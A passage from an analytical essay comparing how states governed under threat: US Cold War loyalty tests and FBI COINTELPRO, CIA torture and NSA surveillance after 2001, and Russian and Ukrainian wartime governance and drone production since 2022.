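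Loyalty tests also deprived the government of expertise. John Service, a diplomat in wartime China, had reported that the Nationalist government was corrupt and that the Communists were gaining support. The State Department dismissed him in 1951, after a review board found reasonable doubt of his loyalty. The suspicions were weak, as they were in the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist the country also lost. Service had shown some of his reports to the editor of a left-wing magazine, but a grand jury had refused to indict him. Robert McNamara, defence secretary during the escalation in Vietnam, later wrote that his colleagues had lacked expert advice on Asia partly because the government had driven out specialists like Service.

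The courts were slow to limit loyalty tests. In 1951 and 1952 the Supreme Court upheld loyalty requirements for political candidates in Maryland, city employees in Los Angeles and teachers in New York. It did strike down an Oklahoma oath that penalised people who had joined an organisation without knowing its aims. The Court restricted federal dismissals more firmly from 1956, after the anticommunist panic had begun to fade. It ruled for Service in 1957, five and a half years after he lost his post.

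### Secret files and covert action

Loyalty tests were at least public, but intelligence agencies also spied on Americans in secret. In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate. Its report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), contrasts this spying with earlier abuses such as the internment of 120,000 Japanese Americans in the Second World War. The internees knew what the government was doing to them and could challenge it in court, though they usually lost, while people under secret surveillance could not. The committee's distinction resembles Glasius's distinction between illiberal and authoritarian practices.

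| Agency | What it did | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Kept domestic intelligence files at headquarters | More than 500,000 files |
| FBI | Listed people to detain in a national emergency | At least 26,000 people at one point |
| CIA | Opened and photographed letters, 1953–1973 | Nearly 250,000 letters |
| National Security Agency | Obtained private telegrams, 1947–1975 | Millions of telegrams |
| Army | Kept files on Americans, mid-1960s to 1971 | About 100,000 people |
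| Internal Revenue Service | Kept intelligence files, 1969–1973 | More than 11,000 people and groups |

The FBI investigated the NAACP for over 25 years to find out whether it had communist connections. A report in the first year said the organisation tended to avoid communists, and nothing the FBI learned later contradicted it. Presidents of both parties used the agency for political purposes. Lyndon Johnson, for example, asked it to check on his critics and the staff of his opponent in the 1964 election.

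From 1956 to 1971 the FBI also ran more than 2,000 operations to disrupt groups it disliked, under a programme called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, and provoked quarrels that could have led to killings between groups. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists the programme's purposes as protecting national security, preventing violence, and "maintaining the existing social and political order".

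These operations brought some benefits. The committee accepted that intelligence work had prevented bombings and foreign spying, and the FBI's campaign probably weakened the violent Ku Klux Klan. But most of the people the committee described were not spies or terrorists, and watching them diverted agents from the Soviet Union. One agent attended a Halloween party for schoolchildren in search of a "dissident". Ordinary criminal investigations, with warrants and trials, could have dealt with much of the violence.

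### Dictators as allies

The United States sometimes overthrew foreign governments it feared would help the Soviet Union. In 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped remove Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and left the shah to rule as an autocrat. The next year the CIA organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz. Because both operations were secret, American voters could not hold anyone responsible for them.

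The shah was a useful ally for a quarter of a century, buying American weapons and allowing listening posts near the Soviet border. In 1979 a revolution replaced him with a government hostile to the United States, and many Iranians still resented the coup. In Guatemala, a series of mostly military governments fought a civil war from 1960 to 1996 in which about 200,000 people died or disappeared. A UN-backed truth commission found the state and its allies responsible for 93 percent of the abuses it documented.

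Support for dictators did not always end this badly. South Korea and Taiwan were repressive states under American protection, and both became rich and then, from the late 1980s, democratic. But there the United States was mainly defending an existing government against a communist neighbour, while in Iran and Guatemala it overthrew a government that was more accountable than the one that followed.

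### Winning despite the abuses

The United States used authoritarian practices for decades and still won the Cold War, so a liberal state that adopts them is not bound to lose. There is little evidence that these practices helped it win. Loyalty boards caught few spies, the FBI spent much of its effort on lawful groups, and segregation gave the Soviet Union material for propaganda. The country also had the world's largest economy, rich allies and an ocean on either side, so it could survive mistakes that might have ruined a weaker state.

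Defenders of the American system reply, with a good deal of truth, that it exposed and corrected its own abuses. After the Church Committee reported, Congress created permanent committees to supervise intelligence, and in 1978 it required warrants for foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the country. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, citizens who documented their government's abuses went to prison or into exile.

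But the committee concluded that checks and balances had "not adequately controlled intelligence activities" and that Congress had seldom asked how the agencies spent their money. Outsiders began the exposure. A former Army intelligence officer, Christopher Pyle, revealed the military's domestic spying in 1970. The next year burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent them to newspapers, and in 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported on the CIA's domestic files. These outsiders needed a free press to publish what they had found and a legislature that could then demand documents, so liberal institutions did make the correction possible. But it came some twenty years after the CIA began opening letters, when relations with Moscow had eased. Few officials were punished. A jury convicted two senior FBI men in 1980 over illegal break-ins, and President Reagan pardoned them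 within months.

The other common reply is that the Soviet bloc was worse, which convincingly explains the outcome in Europe. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. Soviet tanks crushed reform movements in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. American hypocrisy mattered little to people who had seen this. However, the reply offers little support for the practices themselves, because a country that benefits from being less repressive than its rival loses some of that benefit whenever it copies the rival.

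The comparison also looked different elsewhere. A 1952 US government report on propaganda, which Dudziak quotes, found that anticolonialism and racial resentment mattered far more than anticommunism in South and Southeast Asia. People there had lived under European rule, not Soviet rule. Many Guatemalans had likewise never seen a Soviet soldier, but could blame the United States for the loss of their elected government.

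## The United States after 2001: torture, detention and mass surveillance

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people in New York, at the Pentagon and in Pennsylvania. The United States was then the only superpower and faced no enemy strong enough to conquer it. The argument that a free country may suspend some liberties to avoid total defeat was therefore much weaker than in 1950. But officials expected more attacks on American cities, and within a year the government was secretly using interrogation methods that it condemned in other countries.

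### Methods borrowed from an old enemy

In 2002 the CIA hired two psychologists to design its interrogations. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, pointed out in a speech that neither had ever conducted an interrogation (*Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, Congressional Record, 2014). The CIA (2013) defended their experience in its formal reply to the committee. Both had worked for years in an air force programme that trained Americans to withstand capture by exposing them to rough treatment. A separate inquiry by the Senate Armed Services Committee found in 2008 that this training drew partly on methods that Chinese communists had used in the Korean War to extract false confessions. The CIA was therefore copying methods that an authoritarian enemy had used to produce propaganda rather than accurate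 information.

The CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad, at least 26 of whom did not meet its own standard for detention. Interrogators kept one prisoner awake for seven and a half days. They waterboarded three prisoners, pouring water over their faces to make them feel they were drowning. CIA officers also threatened to harm the families of at least three prisoners, according to extracts in Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*. Gul Rahman, a prisoner, died in November 2002, probably of hypothermia, after guards chained him to a concrete floor. In the same years, the State Department's annual human rights reports criticised other governments for depriving prisoners of sleep and forcing them to stand for long periods.

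The CIA also concealed what it was doing. It refused to answer questions from the committee's chairman in 2002, and the full committee did not hear of the methods until September 2006. At first, White House officials helped to keep the programme from Colin Powell, the secretary of state, because they feared he would "blow his stack". In 2005 CIA officers destroyed videotapes of two prisoners' interrogations, shortly after the agency's lawyers raised concerns that Congress might find out about them. The CIA denies deliberately misleading anyone but accepts that some of its statements were inaccurate.

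### Did torture produce useful intelligence?

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) tested 20 cases in which the CIA had claimed that its methods stopped a plot or led to a capture. The committee's staff spent more than three years reading over six million pages of CIA records and published a 500-page summary. The CIA had told the Justice Department that its methods produced "otherwise unavailable" information that saved lives, and none of the 20 cases met that standard. In every case, the government already had the information from another source, the tortured prisoner's information played no part, or the plot was not a real threat.

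The CIA reviewed the same 20 cases and reached nearly the opposite result. It found its claims consistently accurate in 11 cases and imprecise or mistaken on minor points in eight. In the last case, it found that it had wrongly said prisoners' information helped to stop an attack on the American consulate in Karachi. The information had only prompted the consulate to take more precautions. The committee and the CIA also disagree about the courier who led the agency to Osama bin Laden in 2011. The committee found that the agency had obtained much of the critical intelligence on the courier independently of the programme. The CIA replied that he was one name among many until prisoners' statements showed his importance.

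Part of this dispute is about what to compare the results with. If a prisoner names an accomplice after a week without sleep, the CIA counts the name as a product of its programme. But he might have given the same name to a patient interrogator who knew his file. The CIA took no position on whether other methods would have worked, calling the answer "unknowable". That concession weakens its case more than any single error in the 20 examples, because the agency had told the Justice Department that the methods were necessary. The CIA also admitted that it had never comprehensively studied their effectiveness.

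Six of the committee's seven Republicans dissented, stating that they had no doubt the programme saved lives, according to the television station KEYT. Their minority report, more than 100 pages long (Fortune, 2014), accused the majority of bias. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) records that they cited the CIA's director, John Brennan, who had called the study a "prosecutor's brief". The study has a real weakness in that its staff interviewed nobody. A criminal investigation was under way, and the CIA would not make its employees give interviews. The staff relied instead on transcripts of earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general and on messages officers wrote at the time.

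Those messages are hard to dismiss as hindsight, because officers at the secret prisons protested repeatedly at the time. The National Security Archive's *Torture Report Finally Released* quotes part of a passage in which one officer wrote that he intended to get off the "train" before it crashed. The CIA also had its own experience to draw on, and in 1989 it had told the committee that inhumane methods "will probably result in false answers".

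Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a Libyan whom the CIA had sent to Egypt for interrogation, falsely said under torture that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda in chemical and biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim at the United Nations in February 2003 to justify invading Iraq. Al-Libi later withdrew it. The government would probably have invaded anyway, but torture had given it bad evidence on one of the most important decisions of the period.

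Coercion may sometimes have produced a useful lead, but the record shows that the CIA could not demonstrate a gain that ordinary interrogation would have missed. The agency spent well over $300 million on the programme, according to the study's figure as reported by the campaign group Human Rights First.

### Allies, recruits and the Iraq war

According to the committee, as reproduced in RealClearWorld's *Findings from the U.S. Senate Report on CIA Interrogation Methods* (2014), the programme had effectively ended by 2006 for reasons that included press disclosures, legal concerns and "reduced cooperation from other nations". The CIA disputes how much harm this did. It concedes that one foreign partner stopped sharing information that could lead to the capture of terrorists because the Americans might mistreat them, but reports that partners in general shared far more about terrorism after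 2001 than before.

Both statements are credible. Allies had their own reasons to fight al-Qaeda, so they kept working with Washington while protecting themselves from its methods. Some of the governments that helped most faced trouble at home for it. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence of kidnapping a cleric in Milan. It also convicted two Italian intelligence employees. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland for hosting a secret CIA prison. Poland's former president did not admit to the prison until the Senate study appeared. Even Brennan, who defended the value of the intelligence, wrote that the methods impaired America's ability to lead.

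The effect on recruitment by armed groups is less certain. Alberto Mora, formerly the US Navy's chief lawyer, told the Senate in 2008 that some senior officers considered two symbols the leading causes of American combat deaths in Iraq, because they attracted fighters. These were Guantánamo Bay, the American prison in Cuba, and Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq where American soldiers had photographed themselves abusing prisoners. Mora had fought the interrogation policy from inside the Pentagon, and the officers' view was based on impressions. The writer Thomas Joscelyn counted references in 34 messages from al-Qaeda's leaders in 2009 and 2010 and found seven to Guantánamo and 200 to Palestine or Palestinians. But leaders' messages are also an imperfect guide to why people decide to fight.

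Surveys are just as easy to misread, because the United States invaded Iraq in the same period. The Pew Research Center found that 60 percent of Germans viewed the United States favourably in 2002, but only 38 percent did in March 2004. The war probably explains most of that fall. The Abu Ghraib photographs cannot explain it, because they became public a month later. The figure was 42 percent in 2005 and reached 64 percent in 2009, after Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush, although Guantánamo was still open.

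In a BBC World Service poll of 25 countries published in 2007, 67 percent of respondents disapproved of the United States' treatment of prisoners and 73 percent disapproved of the war. People who held both opinions may have disliked the United States for either reason, and no survey from those years separates the two well. The evidence for lasting damage to America's general popularity is therefore weak, but the legal and diplomatic damage is better documented.

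### Guantánamo

The government publicly opened the Guantánamo prison in January 2002, on a naval base in Cuba, because it hoped that American courts would have no power there. The Supreme Court ruled that they did, and in 2008 it gave prisoners a constitutional right to challenge their detention. About 780 men have been held at the prison. *Guantánamo’s “legal black hole” remains US headache* (Crawford, 2026) reports that 15 remained by July 2026.

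Holding these men at Guantánamo brought some security. American intelligence agencies have confirmed that about one in six of those released returned to militant activity, and they suspect that a smaller share of the rest did too. But the government also held many people for years who showed no sign of returning to militancy after their release. Mainland prisons could have held the dangerous ones for a small fraction of Guantánamo's cost, which The New York Times put at about $13 million a year per prisoner in 2019.

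Torture then made it harder to close the prison. In 2023 a military judge threw out the confession of a man accused of organising the 2000 bombing of the warship USS Cole, because his treatment by the CIA had tainted it. Ordinary federal courts had meanwhile convicted hundreds of people of terrorism offences. Prisoners whom the government can neither convict nor safely release grow old in detention. In September 2026 officials reviewed the case of a man whom the CIA had tortured and the military had then held for 20 years without charge (Associated Press, *Man accused of ties to bin Laden has 20-year Guantanamo detention reviewed*, 2026). Brest (2026), in *Guantanamo Bay now a 'geriatric prison' after nearly 25 years*, found no prospect of the detentions ending unless the government acts.

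Soon after taking office, Obama ordered the Guantánamo prison closed within a year, but Congress blocked him from moving prisoners to the mainland. An elected legislature thus prolonged the detentions, with considerable public support. Accountability to voters did little to protect the prisoners, who were foreigners and could not vote.

### Two surveillance programmes

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists thousands of secret documents about American surveillance. The first to be published showed that the NSA was collecting records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls. Three months earlier, a senator had asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", then added "not wittingly".

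The disclosures led the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, to examine in 2014 the collection of telephone records and the programme operated under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets the NSA obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each person.

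| | Telephone records | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | Numbers, times and lengths of calls | Content of emails, calls and messages |
| People covered | Almost everyone in the country | Foreigners abroad (about 89,000 targets in 2013) and anyone in contact with them, including Americans |
| The board on the law | The statute did not authorise it (three of five members) | The statute authorised the core of the programme (all five) |
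| The board on results | No case in which it made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation | About 30 cases in which it first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot |

The NSA's bulk collection of call records covered far more people but achieved far less. The NSA's best example of its success was a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without it. Investigators who already have a suspect can get a court order for his call records, so storing everyone else's records adds little. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies, where the NSA could request them. The NSA shut down this narrower programme in 2019, after it had cost about $100 million over four years and only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

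The board's figures for Section 702 come from the intelligence agencies, and the public cannot check most of the cases. But the board had just rejected the agencies' claims about telephone records, so it did not simply take them at their word. It also had reservations about the program it supported, because the FBI was searching the collected messages for Americans by name without a warrant. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, some of them aimed at protesters and at 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. That year a majority of the board recommended requiring court approval for searches for Americans. The case for spying on foreign suspects therefore does not justify everything the FBI has done with the collected messages.

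### Self-censorship after Snowden

Surveillance can silence people even when no official threatens them, because they may avoid lawful subjects in case somebody is watching. The disclosures came suddenly, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after June 2013.

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, over 32 months. Views had been rising, but after the disclosures they dropped by 20 to 30 percent, depending on the calculation, and kept falling. Articles on other subjects showed no similar change. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could explain part of the drop, since it had probably raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures.

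Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied a broader sample, Google's data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get a user into trouble. After June 2013, searches for terms that people thought might cause trouble with the American government fell by a few percent relative to the others. Both Americans and foreigners changed their behaviour, though by much less than Wikipedia's readers appear to have done.

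An experiment can rule out the influence of the news. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes and reminded a randomly chosen group that the government monitors online activity. Among those who thought surveillance was justified, the reminder made people with unpopular opinions less willing to express them. The sample was small, and participants reported only what they would do.

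The studies each have a different weakness in their design, so their agreement is reasonably good evidence that some people censored themselves. None of them shows how long the self-censorship lasted. Other research found that the public's interest in privacy tools faded within months. The loss to public debate when somebody does not read an article is impossible to measure.

### Lost sales and two European court rulings

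American technology companies feared foreign customers would leave. In August 2013 the think tank ITIF estimated that American cloud-computing firms would lose $22 billion to $35 billion in sales over three years, assuming they lost 10 to 20 percent of the foreign market to competitors. An analyst at the research company Forrester thought the whole industry could lose as much as $180 billion by 2016.

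Some customers left. The German government ended a contract with the telephone company Verizon, and Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in a $4.5 billion deal after learning that the NSA had spied on its president. But the predicted exodus did not happen. Amazon's cloud revenue roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2016, and European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, according to Synergy Research. Sales might have grown faster without the disclosures, but these figures suggest that most customers cared more about price and quality, or had no good alternative.

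The disclosures had a more durable effect in court. European law allows companies to send personal data to another country only if the data will have essentially equivalent protection there. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, used Snowden's documents to argue that Facebook's transfers to the United States failed this test. In 2015 the European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the agreement thousands of companies relied on. In 2020 it struck down its replacement, Privacy Shield, because American surveillance law, including Section 702, went beyond what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge the surveillance. Ireland's regulator later fined Facebook's owner €1.2 billion for continuing its transfers.

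Several European governments also intercept communications in bulk and had trouble meeting the standard that these rulings set for the United States. The rulings still changed American practice. In 2022 President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to limit surveillance of foreigners to what was necessary and proportionate, and created a body to review their complaints. A third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, followed in 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*).

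*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 3,700 organisations were using the framework by November 2026. A French member of parliament has appealed against the 2025 judgment, and Schrems is preparing a new case. His argument concerns a US Supreme Court ruling that let President Trump dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The commission enforces companies' promises under the agreement, and Schrems's organisation, noyb, contends in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that it is no longer independent. EU and US officials disagree, pointing out that the commission can still enforce the law. The courts have yet to decide, but the dispute shows how a change in domestic checks can put an international agreement at risk.

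### How much exposure and reform repaired

Section 702 is the only one of the four practices for which an independent body found a clear security gain that other methods had not supplied. It also had the most oversight from the start, since Congress had debated the law in public and a court approved its rules every year. The telephone programme rested on a secret interpretation of an older law, and the CIA hid its interrogations from most of the committee that was supposed to supervise it. Officials did not have to justify either programme in public, and they kept both for years without establishing whether they worked. Four cases can't prove that secrecy caused the failures, but the pattern is what one would expect if it did.

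Public exposure ended the worst abuses. Obama banned the CIA's interrogation methods by executive order in 2009. Feinstein warned that a later president could reverse the order "with the stroke of a pen", so Congress wrote the ban into law in 2015. Donald Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding and worse, but did not do so as president. The law and his defence secretary's opposition were both obstacles.

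Few people were punished for the abuse of prisoners. A Justice Department investigation of more than 100 prisoners' cases ended in 2012 without charges. The CIA disciplined 16 people but nobody over Rahman's death, and it now calls that failure to discipline anyone a mistake. Snowden, by contrast, faces charges under the Espionage Act and lives in Russia. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the oversight board that had assessed Snowden's disclosures, leaving too few members to conduct official business.

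That loss of trust affected Section 702. In 2026, Democrats withdrew their support for renewing it after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies, and it was due to lapse at midnight on 12 June (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026). The government attributes more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing to information from the programme (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). Collection has continued because existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

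In November some members of both parties wanted to renew Section 702 before a new Democratic majority took its seats. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a Republican senator's plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that Congress would otherwise pass "a very different 702" early in 2027. Opponents want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches for Americans' messages. That rule alone would not stop agencies from buying commercial data on Americans, which AI makes much easier to search.

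The surveillance damaged America's reputation abroad as a free country, which is what an ideological contest is about, but left most of its general popularity intact. Pew found that between 2013 and 2014 the share of Germans who thought the American government respected its people's personal freedoms fell from 81 to 58 percent, while the share with a favourable view of the United States fell only from 53 to 51 percent.

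The CIA's own review of its prisons advised the agency to design every covert action on the assumption that it may eventually leak, and to plan from the start how to end it. That is a better rule than blaming leakers for such damage, as defenders of secret programmes sometimes do on the grounds that foreigners cannot resent what they do not know about.

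## Russia and Ukraine since 2022: two ways of governing a war

Secrecy helped Russia surprise Ukraine on 24 February 2022, but it also undermined the invasion. Russian commanders misled Ukraine about where they would strike, and so outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by twelve to one, according to *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, a study by the British institute RUSI based on Ukrainian military data. The same secrecy left Russian units unprepared to carry out the plan, and they had no other plan when the quick advance failed. *NSC 68*, an American government paper from 1950, had counted secrecy and surprise among a police state's great advantages, but in 2022 they were not enough for Russia to take Kyiv.

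Russia and Ukraine are useful to compare because both armies descend from the Soviet one. Russia had about three and a half times Ukraine's population and nine times its economic output. It was also an established autocracy, while Ukraine had competitive elections, a combative press and a serious corruption problem. However, Ukrainians were defending their homes, NATO countries had trained many of their soldiers since 2014, and Western governments soon supplied weapons. Any of these could explain part of what happened.

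### Bad news and the Russian command

Russia's invasion plan depended on its security services, which had recruited agents across Ukraine to help take over the country. Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2023), in *Russia’s Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War*, found that the services habitually exaggerated their successes and hid weaknesses from their superiors. They greatly overestimated how many agents would actively help, and were so confident that they had already rented flats in Kyiv for the special forces. Investigators later identified about 800 agents in the occupied parts of the Kharkiv region, most of them junior officials in bodies such as the forestry commission.

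Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian intelligence officers, and Danylyuk used to advise Ukraine's government. But *Brass tacks*, an independent study of the Russian army by the European think tank ECFR, describes the same habit. Officers often found it easier to falsify training records or bribe inspectors than to train their soldiers. When whistle-blowers exposed serious mistakes by the leaders of one brigade, the defence ministry first investigated the whistle-blowers.

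Coup-proofed armies commonly promote officers for loyalty, and in Russia this made honest advice rarer. *Armies and Autocrats* (Barany, 2023) reports that a reform between 2007 and 2012 removed about a third of senior officers, including the last who might have disagreed with the Kremlin. Even so, some generals apparently warned Putin that the army wasn't ready for a quick attack on Kyiv. He may therefore have had some of the information he needed, but no parliament or newspaper could hold him accountable for ignoring it.

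Corruption also weakened the Russian army. *The Roots of Russian Military Dysfunction* (2023), an essay from the American think tank FPRI, reports that some commanders drew pay for soldiers who did not exist, which helps explain why armoured vehicles went into battle with only one or two men inside. But the essay also notes that Russia ranked 137th of 180 countries on a corruption index and Ukraine 116th, a small gap for such different results. Transparency International Russia's *Corruption causes and consequences of the war in the Ukraine* concludes that nobody can establish exactly what did most to degrade the army.

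Russia's plan would have been hard for any army. It required columns to advance 150 to 200 miles in 72 hours in winter, or at least 50 miles a day. George Patton's tanks averaged 20 miles a day in the Second World War. Ukraine also stopped the advance on Kyiv largely with massed fire from two artillery brigades, a conventional method that owed little to free institutions.

Two later cases suggest how differently the governments treated criticism from officers. In July 2023 Major General Ivan Popov lost command of a Russian army after complaining that his troops could not counter Ukrainian artillery. A court later sentenced him to five years in prison for fraud, which he denied. In June 2024 Bohdan Krotevych, an officer in Ukraine's Azov brigade, publicly accused a Ukrainian general of needless losses, and President Volodymyr Zelensky replaced the general that evening. Still, Ukrainian soldiers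 have often accused their commanders of reporting lost positions as held.

### Drones from volunteers and small firms

Ukraine began the war short of shells, but many engineers, programmers and hobbyists wanted to help. Volunteers bought civilian drones, adapted them to drop grenades and taught soldiers to fly them. Charities raised money from the public and sent equipment straight to units. By 2023 many units were using first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using an onboard camera. They cost a few hundred dollars each.

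Ukraine's government helped drone makers by cutting taxes on imported parts and allowing them a profit of up to 25 percent on state contracts. By its own count, Ukraine had seven drone makers before the invasion and about 500 in 2025. It reported making more than 2.2 million drones in 2024, and the defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Nobody outside the government can check these totals, and a government at war has reasons to exaggerate.

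How the drones reached soldiers mattered as much as the number. Soldiers talked directly to manufacturers, who could change a radio frequency or an antenna within days when Russian jamming defeated the old one. The state later built this feedback into its purchasing. A unit uploads video of a strike and earns points once officials verify it (40 for a destroyed tank under the 2025 rules). It spends the points on its choice of competing models in an online shop called Brave1 Market, and the state pays. A manufacturer whose drones fail loses customers quickly, which matters when so many drones are lost (about 90 percent in the first months of the war, according to RUSI).

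The system also has drawbacks. Units end up with many incompatible models, units with popular commanders attract more donations, and most makers have depended on Chinese parts. Rewarding units for filmed strikes may also lead them to neglect useful work that earns fewer points. In RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine’s drone warriors* (2025), the analyst Bob Tollast observes that Ukraine's small, semi-independent units did very well while Russia had no advanced drone operation of its own, but that Ukraine now needs a clear central plan. Ukraine had already moved in that direction by creating a separate drone branch of its armed forces in 2024 and concentrating money on the best units.

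### Russia copies the method and adds scale

Russia had volunteer drone makers too, but their inventions spread unevenly through the army. In August 2024 the defence ministry founded a central drone organisation called Rubicon, which the Ukrainian newspaper Kyiv Independent describes as an attempt to replicate the volunteer groups. According to FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), its units get drones directly from manufacturers and send feedback straight back, as Ukrainian units do; its researchers study results, its instructors teach new tactics to the rest of the army, and its combat detachments go wherever Russia most wants to advance.

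Those detachments mainly attack Ukrainian drone crews and the vehicles that supply the front. They helped Russia retake its Kursk region in 2025, and some Ukrainian brigades blame them for later losses of ground, because infantry cannot hold a position without supplies. So far they have not produced a breakthrough. Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, and the authorised size of a standard detachment rose from 149 to 474.

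Russia also used its larger industrial base. Putin reported that the country made about 140,000 drones in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2024. Iran supplied the first Shahed long-range attack drones, and Russia then built its own version at a large factory in Tatarstan. Russia launched more than 6,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in July 2025, compared with just over 400 in July 2024.

These changes overturned some early judgements. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded near the start of the war that Russia could not sustain a long fight under economic sanctions. It was also a mistake to treat the failures of 2022 as proof that autocracies cannot learn. Egmont Institute's *Beyond Lessons Learned* describes a Russian learning system that connects the ministry's researchers with volunteers, veterans, private developers and military bloggers. But it also describes a "political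 ceiling" that prevents Russia from correcting its strategy. Bloggers may complain about bad radios and incompetent colonels, but Igor Girkin, a nationalist commander who wanted Russia to fight harder, went to prison in 2024 after ridiculing Putin himself.

### Who leads at the end of 2026

The advantage in drones has shifted even within 2026. ZN.ua's *Військова машина Путіна дає збій в епоху БпЛА*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, described Ukraine as taking the initiative while Russia adapted too slowly. But in September Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wrote that he had returned from a visit more alarmed than at any time since the war began, according to Легалов's *Россия развивается*, a Radio Liberty article in Russian. Schmidt's companies supply drones to Ukraine.

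One reason for alarm was a new jet-powered Russian drone, too fast for many of Ukraine's defences. Early in the summer, nearly half of these drones got through, but Ukraine's general staff now reports shooting down 77.4 percent (Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*). On 6 December, the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the figure at 80 percent and called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

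Ukraine therefore leads in cheap defence against drones. It also appears to lead in strikes on supplies and air defences well behind the front. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, still considered these strikes effective in September, and Russia has ordered both Rubicon and a separate drone brigade to stop them. Drapatyi claims that longer-range attacks have crippled more than half of Russia's oil refining capacity (Fenbert (2026), in *Destroying Russian ballistic missile launchers, disabling oil refineries*).

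Russia has a clear lead in ballistic missiles. *Ukraine’s sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026) identifies them as the main gap in Ukraine's defences. Zelensky complained in October that the United States had sent only 24 Patriot interceptors in three months, when Ukraine needed 350 a month, according to *Ukrainian President Zelensky asks parliament to extend martial law* (IANS, 2026). That is about 2 percent of the requirement. Russia is also making progress on autonomous drones. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv with self-guiding drones on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can choose and attack targets without an operator.

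Neither side is close to victory on the ground. *Russia Will Lose the War, Ukraine's Top General Says*, published by the state outlet UNITED24 Media, gives Drapatyi's figure for land retaken in 2026 as just over 1,200 square kilometres, or about 0.2 percent of Ukraine.

### What Ukraine restricted

Ukraine also limited freedom in order to fight. Martial law, in force since the day of the invasion, lets the authorities restrict movement and public gatherings, take private property, and require people to work. Most men aged 18 to 60 could not leave the country, but in August 2025 the government exempted those under 23. Parliament has to renew martial law every 90 days, and did so in October 2026 with 293 votes, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *Парламент поддержал продление военного положения в Украине* (2026).

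| | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | No national elections under martial law | Held in 2024; officials barred the main anti-war candidate and reported 87 percent for Putin |
| Television news | The main channels combined in a government-funded broadcast | The state controls the main channels |
| Independent press | Works online and investigates officials | The authorities closed or blocked most outlets in 2022 |
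| Criticism of the army | Common, even from serving soldiers | Up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" |
| Street protest | Restricted by law, but police allowed the protests of July 2025 | About 20,000 detentions for opposing the war |

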